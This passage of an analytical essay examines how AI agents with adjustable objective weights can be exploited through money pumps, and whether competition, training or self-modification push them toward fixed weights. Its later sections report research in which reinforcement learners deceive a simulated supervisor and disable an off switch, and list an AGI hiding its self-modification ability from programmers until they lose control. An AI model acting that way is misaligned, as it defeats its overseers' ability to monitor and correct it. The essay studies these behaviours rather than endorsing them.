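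When firms compete, this profit goes back to the consumer. The contracts still contain a tempting option that nobody ends up choosing, but what the consumer receives over *T* periods now maximises

$$u(c_1) + \delta u(c_2) + \dots + \delta^{T-2}u(c_{T-1}) + \beta\,\delta^{T-1}u(c_T)$$

where $\delta$ is an ordinary discount factor and $\beta$, here one half, is the extra discount on everything after the present. Only the last period gets too little weight. This is because each time the consumer is due to cut back, the firm offers to postpone the cut by one period, until there are no more periods left.

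This matters less as the contract gets longer. If $\delta$ is 1 and income is 1 per period, the consumer gets about 3.8% less total satisfaction than under the best plan over three periods, and about 0.4% less over thirty. Gottlieb and Zhang prove that when $\delta$ is below 1 and satisfaction has an upper limit, the absolute loss, not just the percentage, shrinks to zero as the contract lengthens, measured by the consumer's long-run preferences. With a long contract, a naive consumer with changing tastes can therefore do almost as well as a consistent one in a competitive market, which again leaves little for selection to act on.

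The result has several exceptions. The loss persists for sophisticated consumers, who want contracts without the flexible options. It also persists when firms don't know how strongly a consumer favours the present, and when consumers can sign contracts with several firms at once, since they can borrow from one firm to get around a commitment to another. If one firm has all the bargaining power, long contracts waste nothing, but the firm keeps the gains and the consumer is worse off than if they had refused the contract.

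Contracts for work also turn out worse. Suppose a naive agent with the same impatience must do 31 hours of work over five days, and the burden of each day's work is the square of the hours. Working 6.2 hours a day would give a total burden of about 192. Under the contract that Gottlieb and Zhang predict, the agent works 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, for a total of 341. On each of the first four days, it puts off most of the remaining work until the next day, when it expects to finish. A sophisticated agent that could commit itself on the first day would work 3.4 hours that day and 6.9 on each of the others, for a total burden of about 202. An AI agent hired to complete a long job is more like this worker than like someone spreading out their consumption.

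In some short contracts, a right to cancel can help consumers who strongly favour the present, because firms lend them less when they can walk away. Gottlieb and Zhang show that this benefit disappears when the contract is long enough.

### An agent that deals with one seller

Laibson imagines someone who values an apple at $10 million because they think eating one will save their life. They still pay the ordinary price, because many farms sell apples. But if they think only one farm's apples will work, that farm can charge them a fortune.

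A shopping agent may be closer to the second position. The theorem takes changes in taste as given, so it does not cover a seller that causes them. If a seller's web page can shift an agent's weights, the seller can shift them towards a feature that only its own product has, and so become the only supplier of what the agent now looks for. A seller that can use a copy of the same model can also test which messages work before the agent arrives.

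An agent that collects several quotes before each trade recovers much of the protection. If other sellers will exchange X and Y for a fee of 0.1, a trader who shifts the agent's weights can't charge close to 6. But a broker who earned that fee on every trade would still gain from making the agent reverse its trades, and a hundred round trips would cost the agent 20.

Quotes help only if the agent acts on them. In *Procrastination and competition failure*, Andre, Heidhues and colleagues model consumers who wrongly expect to switch providers soon. They may not bother to choose the best provider at the start and may not switch later, so competition is weak at both stages. The contracts assistant could make a similar mistake by taking the first document service it found because it expected to compare others next week.

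### Whether losing agents disappear

Even if some agents lose money in this way, competition will not necessarily remove them. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, considers the argument that it will, applied to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems roughly as capable as people across a wide range of mental work. On this argument, developers will put great effort into making such systems competent, customers will drop the weaker ones, and AI systems will help to improve their successors. Being exploitable seems to interfere with competence, so the most advanced systems should avoid it.

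Bales thinks this argument has some force but doubts that it shows agents would become fully immune to exploitation. He points to successful institutions that remain exploitable. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, their three-person board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Democracies change their preferences when a new party takes power, which resembles a change of weights. Each government may be consistent, but the country can pay to set up a policy and then pay again to dismantle it.

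These comparisons show that exploitable institutions can survive, but the comparisons may be weak evidence about trading AI agents. A parliament rarely meets a trader who can repeatedly offer it the same swap, whereas a purchasing agent could receive thousands of offers a day.

Bales argues that immunity to money pumps is less beneficial than it seems. To run a money pump, someone has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and control the goods the agent wants. Someone who can do all this could probably also take advantage of a consistent agent, by lying to it or by knowing more about the market. Making an agent immune also takes effort that developers could put into teaching it to spot fraud or understand finance, and making all of its choices consistent may take more computation than is practical.

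Another difficulty arises if an AI system designs its own successor. A system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must remove one of these preferences to make its successor consistent. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A, which the original system regards as paying for something worse. This difficulty is less serious for an agent whose weights change. An agent that now has a weight of 0.8 and judges the future by it would want a successor fixed at 0.8, because that successor would share all its present preferences. But an hour later, at 0.2, it would want one fixed at 0.2, so the successor's weight would depend on when the agent designed it.

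Bales concludes that competition and development may push AI systems towards consistency, mainly in situations they often face or where exploitation is a serious risk. An assistant might therefore follow strict rules when spending money but still vary its writing style with every request.

Katja Grace reaches a similar conclusion in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021). She argues that the risk of loss gives an agent an incentive to become coherent, meaning to act as if it maximised the expected value of a single utility function. The incentive changes the agent only if the agent notices the inconsistency, faces a large enough risk of loss, cares about that loss and can alter its own preferences. It might not care, because it can view the loss as the sum of several trades it was happy to make.

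Developers or owners could also repair the agent. Owners who pay the fees could easily notice them on a bill. But Grace doubts that creators have much reason to want coherence beyond wanting the agent to share their preferences. If an owner's priorities change from morning to evening, the priorities of an agent that matches them will change too.

Others who notice the problem may have no reason to mention it. Laibson gives an example of banks that charge unexpected fees. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 to run, half the customers pay $60 in avoidable fees, and the other half avoid them with $10 worth of effort. Competition brings the price of opening an account down to $70. An honest rival charges $100 with no extra fees and explains the other bank's fees to everyone. Customers who now understand the fees do better to stay with the first bank and avoid them, for a total of $80. A company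 that warned buyers about their agents' reversals could similarly fail to win them as customers.

Grace thinks a creature that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones would, if its inconsistency were repaired, be more likely to settle on about twelve than to develop some strange new desire. She compares an inconsistent agent to a car whose two drivers take turns at the wheel and want to go to different places, or to a company that cycles through three chief executives and keeps reversing its policies.

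Rohin Shah objects that coherence places no limits on behaviour, since for any series of actions there is some utility function that ranks that series highest. For example, an agent that swaps X for Y and back might simply want Y in the second period. Grace replies that real systems will probably start out wanting ordinary things such as money or clicks, so repairing them should make them pursue the same things less wastefully. Her reply seems right about the direction of change, but she says the pressure towards coherence may be so weak that it is often irrelevant.

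### Whether the repair is a fixed weighting

A business that always wanted the same balance would have little reason to buy an agent with adjustable weights. For other customers, a fixed weighting also has a cost. In the X and Y example, suppose again that only the final holding counts and the weight has just fallen from 0.8 to 0.2. Let *f* be the fee for each swap and *q* the chance that the weight will return to 0.8 before the end. By the user's final weights, an agent that always follows the latest request has an expected score of

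$$q(8 - 2f) + (1-q)(8 - f)$$

while an agent fixed at 0.8 keeps X and has an expected score of $8q + 2(1-q)$. The adjustable agent does better when

$$q < \frac{6 - f}{6 + f}$$

At a fee of 1, the user should prefer the adjustable agent unless the chance of a reversal is above about 71%. At a fee of 5, the threshold is 9%. Competition between sellers lowers fees, which makes adjustable agents more attractive. Fixed weights are most useful against a single seller who can charge nearly 6.

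It is hard to say how many customers would leave a provider if they could not redirect its agents. The methods described earlier for setting weights at the time of use at least show that developers are working on adjustable models.

A provider could sell several models, each with a different fixed weighting. Each model would be consistent, but a user who switches between them could still be exploited. For example, the careful model might buy X in the morning, and the fast one might pay to swap X for Y in the afternoon. If the user goes back to the careful model the next day, it will pay to get X back. Bales's example of successive governments and Grace's company with three chief executives have the same structure.

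The user could instead have an agent with a stable rule for changing its weights. For example, the agent could estimate the chance of a reversal and follow a new request only if that has the higher expected score. The table shows the results at a fee of 1, again scored by the user's final weights. It includes Thornley's rule of refusing worse versions of rejected options.

| Agent | 50% chance of a return to 0.8 | 90% chance of a return to 0.8 |
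|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.8 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Always follows the latest request | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Refuses worse versions of rejected options | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Follows a request only if the forecast favours it | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Thornley's rule has the lowest expected score here because an agent following it cannot return to X. Customers who judged agents by these scores would choose the agent that forecasts. When the chance of a reversal is 50%, that agent will sometimes finish with X minus 2, but it takes the risk because following the request is worth more on average.

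Bales does not fully accept Thornley's case for incomplete preferences. He wants to predict how AI systems will behave, and he suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for that purpose. Both could be right about the same agent, because Thornley's rule can make it behave like a fixed-weight agent within a single episode.

The forecasting agent depends on a good estimate of *q*, and *q* may vary with the source of the change. Changes the user makes with a slider may usually last, while changes that appear after the agent reads a seller's page may usually disappear once it reads something else. An agent that kept a record of both could follow the user's changes and refuse to trade on the others.

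## Whether training favours agents with fixed weights

Training can teach an agent to avoid a loss only if the loss happens during training and lowers the agent's score. Some training episodes must therefore contain a change of weights, and the score must include the fees or wasted work that follow. Most training of weight-conditioned agents doesn't meet the first requirement. Developers typically draw one weight vector for each episode, as de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) note in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*.

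Suppose the agent holds X, which scores 8 a period at a weight of 0.8 and 2 at a weight of 0.2. For a fee of 1, it can swap X for Y, which scores 2 and 8 at those weights. One version of the agent always follows the latest weight, and another keeps the first weight it received. If the weight stays at 0.8 for three periods, both versions keep X and score 24. If it stays at 0.2, both swap to Y at once and score 23. Training on such episodes therefore favours neither version, although they will behave differently as soon as the weight changes partway through an episode.

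The agent's behaviour after a change then depends on how its network generalises. De las Heras Molins and colleagues changed the weights of a Tetris-playing agent partway through a run. For the first 500 steps the weights favoured dropping pieces quickly and clearing combinations, and after that they favoured only rotating pieces. The agent began rotating pieces much more often after a short delay, which the researchers attribute to the memory in its network. This was a single illustrative run, and there was no fee for changing course. It suggests that following the latest weights is a plausible default, but it doesn't show how such an agent would respond to a fee.

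If episodes include weight changes but the score leaves out the fees, training pushes the agent to follow every change, whatever the fee. With weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, following each change earns 24 before fees and keeping X earns 18, so the agent will learn to swap whether the fee is 1 or 20. The simulated investment fund described earlier would have this effect, because its agents pay no separate trading fees.

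### Agents that ignore their weights by accident

Ordinary training can also leave an agent insensitive to its weights, even without a money pump. De las Heras Molins and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each objective's weight and the reward the agent collected for it. In Tetris, the correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87. In the game Snake, one correlation was −0.66, so the agent tended to collect less of that reward as the objective's weight rose. In a battle-arena game, one correlation was only 0.06.

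Common measures of quality can hide this. One of them, expected utility, averages the scores of the agent's best recorded results for each weight vector. This is accurate only if the agent would deliver the best result when asked, which it may not. In the battle-arena game, an agent with no weight input scored 2.31 on this measure and the weight-conditioned agent scored 1.69, though both figures vary widely across weight vectors. A developer who relied on this measure would pick the agent with the fixed tradeoff, for reasons unrelated to exploitation.

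### Which weights the score uses

When the weights change during training episodes, the behaviour that training rewards depends on which weights define a good outcome. Suppose the weight is 0.8 in the first period and 0.2 in the second and third, and the agent earns value every period. It starts with X and can buy Y for 1.

| Behaviour | Scored by initial weights | Scored by current weights | Scored by final weights |
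|---|---|---|---|
| Keep X | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Buy Y when the weight changes | 11 | 23 | 17 |
| Buy Y at the start | 5 | 17 | 23 |

Scoring by initial weights rewards an agent for ignoring the change. This comes closest to training for a fixed weighting, but the weighting is fixed only within an episode, since the next episode may start at 0.2. Scoring by final weights rewards an agent for acting on a request before the user makes it. An agent that can't foresee the request would have to guess from how often such changes occurred in training. Scoring by current weights rewards an agent for following the user when the request arrives, but may also reward it for influencing what the user asks for.

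### When a switch is worth its fees

Scoring by current weights does not favour every switch. Suppose the weight falls to 0.2 for *d* periods and then returns to 0.8 for a long time, and each swap costs *c*. Holding Y gains 6 in each period of the shift, and the agent pays *c* to get Y and *c* to get X back. Switching therefore pays only if

$$6d > 2c$$

At a fee of 1, even a shift of one period is worth following. At a fee of 5, the shift must last at least two periods, and at a fee of 9, at least four. If the episode ends before the weight returns, the agent pays only one fee and the condition becomes 6*d* > *c*, where *d* is the length of the shift in periods and *c* is the fee.

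The size of the change matters as well. When the weight on the first objective is *w*, Y scores 10 − 20*w* more than X, so the condition becomes

$$(10 - 20w)\,d > 2c$$

If the fee is 4 and the shift lasts three periods, the agent should buy Y only if the weight falls below about 0.37. If the weight is between 0.37 and 0.5, the agent should keep X, even though Y would score higher in each of those periods.

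Usually the agent won't know how long a shift will last. Suppose that half of the shifts in training last one period and half last ten, that they look the same at the start, and that the fee is 9. An agent that never switches gains nothing. One that switches at once loses 12 on each short shift and gains 42 on each long one, an average gain of 15. One that waits one period before switching pays no fees on short shifts and gains 36 on long ones, an average of 18. Waiting two periods lowers the average to 15. The best of these policies is therefore to wait one period. An agent that did so would seem to an observer to have fixed weights during a short shift and adjustable ones during a long shift.

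This threshold protects the agent only against changes like those in its training. An agent trained on shifts of three periods will accept fees of just under 9 each way. A trader who can lower the weight for a single period could charge 8 for Y and 8 for the return to X, so the agent would pay 16 for a gain of 6. The outcome is dominated, because even someone who cares only about the second objective would value one period with Y at most 10 more than one with X.

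If only the final holding counts, how long the shift lasts doesn't matter in itself. Training would then favour the forecasting rule described earlier, which follows a request unless the weight is likely enough to return.

### Recent training with changing preferences

Recent projects that train or test language models on users who change their minds mostly score how well the model fits the user's current preference. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) lets a user's preferences change at any time and counts an error whenever the agent's action differs from the best one under the preferences at that moment. This measure ignores anything lost by switching, unless the definition of the best action already includes it.

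*Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) splits conversations into single turns for training and supplies the correct reading of the user's preferences at the previous turn. Adding reinforcement learning raised average alignment with the user by 22%. This training is useful for recognising a change in preferences, but because each turn is scored alone, the score covers at most half of a round trip, in which an agent accepts one offer and later accepts another that reverses it.

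Longer conversations don't necessarily add the missing penalty. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turn standard test questions into conversations in which the user adds details, revises them or moves on from a related task. For example, a user asks for a restaurant in New York, then changes the location to Brooklyn. Every conversation ends on the original question, so the researchers can check the last answer automatically. On grade-school mathematics, GPT 5.5 scored 99% when it received the whole question at once, 97% after two revisions, and 80.5% after two changes of each type.

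These are changes to the task rather than to objective weights, and only the last answer counts. In the coding tests, each turn has its own limit on tool calls, so calls wasted on an early request don't reduce the number left for the final one. A developer who trained on such conversations would reward a model for tracking the latest request, however many calls it had used on the earlier ones.

Tests of long-term memory have the same gap. In *HorizonBench* (2026), a model chooses among five responses, one of which best fits the user's current preferences. *EvoArena* (2026) includes conversation histories in which new experiences or constraints change a preference one to five times. These histories are meant to model natural change rather than "arbitrary binary reversals". That is sensible for testing memory, but training on them would probably give an agent little practice with the return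 to an earlier preference that completes a money pump.

A robot comes closer to learning when its weights should move. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026) train a four-legged robot to carry loose, stacked boxes over slopes and steps. It has one weight for movement and another for keeping the boxes stable. In the first phase of training, the weights stay constant within each episode. In the second, the researchers freeze the policy and train a separate network, which they call a weight adjuster, to change the weights as the robot moves. They penalise abrupt changes by

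$$\lambda_t \, \lVert w_t - w_{t-1} \rVert^2$$

where $\lambda_t$ lies between 0.02 and 0.5 and is higher when the robot is moving steadily.

This penalty discourages sudden switches, but the adjuster can avoid most of it by moving gradually. At the highest $\lambda_t$, the penalty for moving from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8) is 0.36 in one step but totals only 0.06 in six equal steps. By contrast, an agent that swaps X for Y pays the full trading fee however slowly its weights move.

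In trials on a real robot, the system with adjustable weights succeeded 85% of the time on average across eight tasks, compared with 67.5% for a system trained on a single reward with fixed weights. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of changing the weights, because the adjustable system also had an extra training phase, different rules for dropped boxes, and twice as many simulated robots in the first phase.

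The adjuster itself learns from one reward with fixed coefficients, which combines following speed commands with keeping the boxes in place. It changes the weights during an episode to serve a fixed overall objective. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar controller for teams of agents to set each agent's weights at every step.

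### Training against the hardest preferences

An adversary could in principle search for the weight changes that hurt an agent most. *Which Preferences to Train On?*, by Lee, Cho and Park (2026), introduces a method called MAESTRO, in which an adversary chooses the weights a language model trains on. The method states the weights in the prompt, for example as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". It draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over weight vectors controlled by one positive number $\alpha_i$ for each objective. Training then solves

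$$\max_\theta \min_\alpha \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha)} \big[ J_w(\pi_\theta) \big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $J_w$ is its average weighted score under *w*.

In each round, the adversary draws eight weight vectors, scores the model's responses to them, and estimates how the average score would change if each $\alpha_i$ rose. It then updates

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i \, e^{-\eta \hat g_i}$$

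where $\hat g_i$ is that estimate and $\eta$ sets the step size. If raising $\alpha_i$ would help the model, the adversary lowers it. The model then trains on 64 responses with weights drawn from the new distribution.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. When harmlessness competed with helpfulness, MAESTRO scored 0.76 on its worst weight vector, while the best alternative, which merges separately trained models, scored 0.41 on its own worst. MAESTRO took about 9 hours of GPU time, compared with about 102 for training a separate model for each of eleven weight vectors. On summarisation, where the two objectives barely conflicted, three of the four alternatives scored higher than MAESTRO on their worst weight vectors.

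The training also made the model more responsive to its weights. When Lee and colleagues changed only the objectives named in the prompt, the trained model's responses covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's. This training therefore pushes the model away from a fixed weighting. But the weights stay constant within each response, so the adversary can find weights for which the model performs badly, but not changes of weights that would lose it money.

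Extending the adversary to whole sequences would require a different score. MAESTRO's adversary selects for low scores, whether or not the agent could have done better. In the X and Y example, it would choose a weight of 0.5, where both holdings score 5 and switching has no purpose. To find money pumps, the adversary would have to compare the agent's score with the score it would have received by refusing every offer.

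That comparison would push the agent towards never trading. At a fee of 9, an agent that switches at once loses 12 if the adversary makes the shift last one period, while an agent that always keeps X loses nothing by this standard. The adversary never has to offer a shift long enough to make switching worthwhile, so worst-case training could produce the rigid behaviour that average-case training does not.

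The result changes again if the agent is compared with the best choice in hindsight. Keeping X then looks bad too, since it forgoes 42 on a shift of ten periods. A safer rule is to wait until the forgone value equals the two fees, which takes three periods here, and then switch. If the shift then lasts one more period, the agent has forgone 18 and paid 18 in fees, for a total of 36. That is twice the cost of switching at once, and no other length of shift gives a worse ratio.

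### Whether the learning algorithm can use the signal

Even repeated losses during training may not change an agent's behaviour. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study agents whose chosen actions do not always take effect, for example because a supervisor steps in. They find that some common algorithms learn as if nobody interfered.

In the main test, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or for real, but 10% of the time it ends up in the setting it didn't choose. It can complete the task honestly, for a reward of 0 in simulation or 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw, for a reward of 1 in simulation or 3 in reality. If the agent chooses to work for real, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the real agent abort, for a reward of −3. The last column below follows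 from these rules.

| Algorithm | Setting chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Behaves honestly | Cheats | 2.7 |

The differences come from what each algorithm assumes about the next action. Q-learning estimates the future using the best next action, even if the supervisor would not allow it:

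$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Virtual Sarsa uses the action the agent's own policy would choose, while empirical Sarsa uses the action actually taken. Empirical Sarsa therefore avoids situations where it expects interference, but it still ignores interference with its current action. Evolution strategies compare whole policies by their total reward, so they find the one that deceives the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt trained each agent for ten million steps in 100 separate runs, and Q-learning ended with the same losing policy every time.

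A change of weights has a similar effect to interference, because an agent that will have different weights tomorrow will take a different action from the one its present weights would choose. Langlois and Everitt did not study changing weights, but the parallel explains why the conditioned network of Abels and colleagues is naive. Its target assumes that the agent will take the best next action under its present weights, just as Q-learning assumes that nobody will interfere. The alternative target given earlier, which uses the next weights to predict the next action, corresponds to Empirical Sarsa and produces a sophisticated agent.

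Q-learning can learn to plan for weight changes if the developer treats them as part of the environment. Langlois and Everitt point out that it accounts for interference represented this way. If the state includes the current weights, and the score at each step uses the weights in force at that step, Q-learning should be able to find the switching threshold. If the target instead uses the same weight vector for the whole future, training on more episodes with reversals will not help.

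Neither kind of learning is safer in every case. In another test, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless the agent first disabled an off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning left the switch alone, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies learned to disable it. In a third test, the agent could drink whisky that made many of its later actions random. The Q-learning agents drank it, and the others learned to avoid it. Everitt and colleagues described the same tradeoff for changes to an agent's reward function.

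The language models discussed here mostly learn by policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of responses that scored well. Langlois and Everitt did not test these methods. Methods that use an episode's total reward seem closer to evolution strategies, so they would probably account for weight changes if the episodes contained any.

### Pressure from within the agent

An agent might also stabilise its own weights, without any reward for doing so. Omohundro argued that agents will try to preserve their goals, but he allowed some exceptions. For example, an agent that others can blackmail may gain by giving itself a visible dislike of paying, since blackmailers would then have less reason to threaten it.

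*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) extends this exception to an agent's dealings with its future selves. If they will want different things from what the agent wants now, they are like other agents whose behaviour it would like to improve, so it may change its preferences to control them.

Their example is an agent with the kind of discounting that Ainslie favours, which values a reward *t* days away at 1/(1 + *t*) of its size. On Monday, 16 on Tuesday is worth 8 and 30 on Wednesday is worth 10, so it plans to wait, but on Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16. To prevent this, the agent could change its discounting rule on Monday to

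$$\frac{1}{1 + t + m}$$

where *m* is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday, with *m* = 1, the two rewards are again worth 8 and 10, and the agent waits.

The repaired agent still discounts the same delay differently on different days. On Monday it values a reward one day away at half as much as an immediate one, and on Tuesday at two thirds as much. The relative importance it gives to particular dates stays constant. As in Pitis's example of work and play, consistency requires the weights to change predictably.

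Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an agent could not approve of its future self choosing differently, because if it did, its present preferences would already include those choices. This seems right, but it limits how far Omohundro's argument applies to an assistant. If the assistant's lasting goal is to do what its user currently asks, a change of request leaves that goal unchanged. The assistant has a reason to keep its weights fixed only if it treats its present weights as its own goals.

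Miller and Yampolskiy also expect inconsistency to be common, because most ways of discounting the future produce it. But this is little evidence about which ways developers will use. The standard training target uses a single constant discount factor, which avoids the inconsistency.

They give several reasons why even an inconsistent agent might leave its preferences alone:

- Its creators may have blocked such changes.
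- It may dislike the change itself.
- It may have more urgent things to do.
- It may want to hide the ability from its programmers until they no longer control it.
- It may be able to bind its future self in another way, for example by reducing that self's intelligence or information so that it defers to the earlier plan.
- If it expects to travel near the speed of light or close to a black hole, it would lack an absolute measure of elapsed time on which to base the new rule.

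All of this requires foresight, which naive agents such as the conditioned network lack. For self-control, the agent must also be able to rewrite its weights, remove options, or store a plan that its later self will follow. A language model in an ordinary conversation can't edit its own parameters, and its user can replace the weights in the prompt regardless of what the model has planned. The model could still remove options by signing a contract that it cannot cancel.

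Training may strengthen or weaken such self-control, depending on the fees. Suppose the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and then 0.8, and an agent holds itself to 0.8 throughout. It keeps X and earns 18, scored by the current weights. If the fee is 1, an agent that follows the user earns 22, so training would discourage self-control. If the fee is 5, following the user earns only 14, so training would reinforce self-control.
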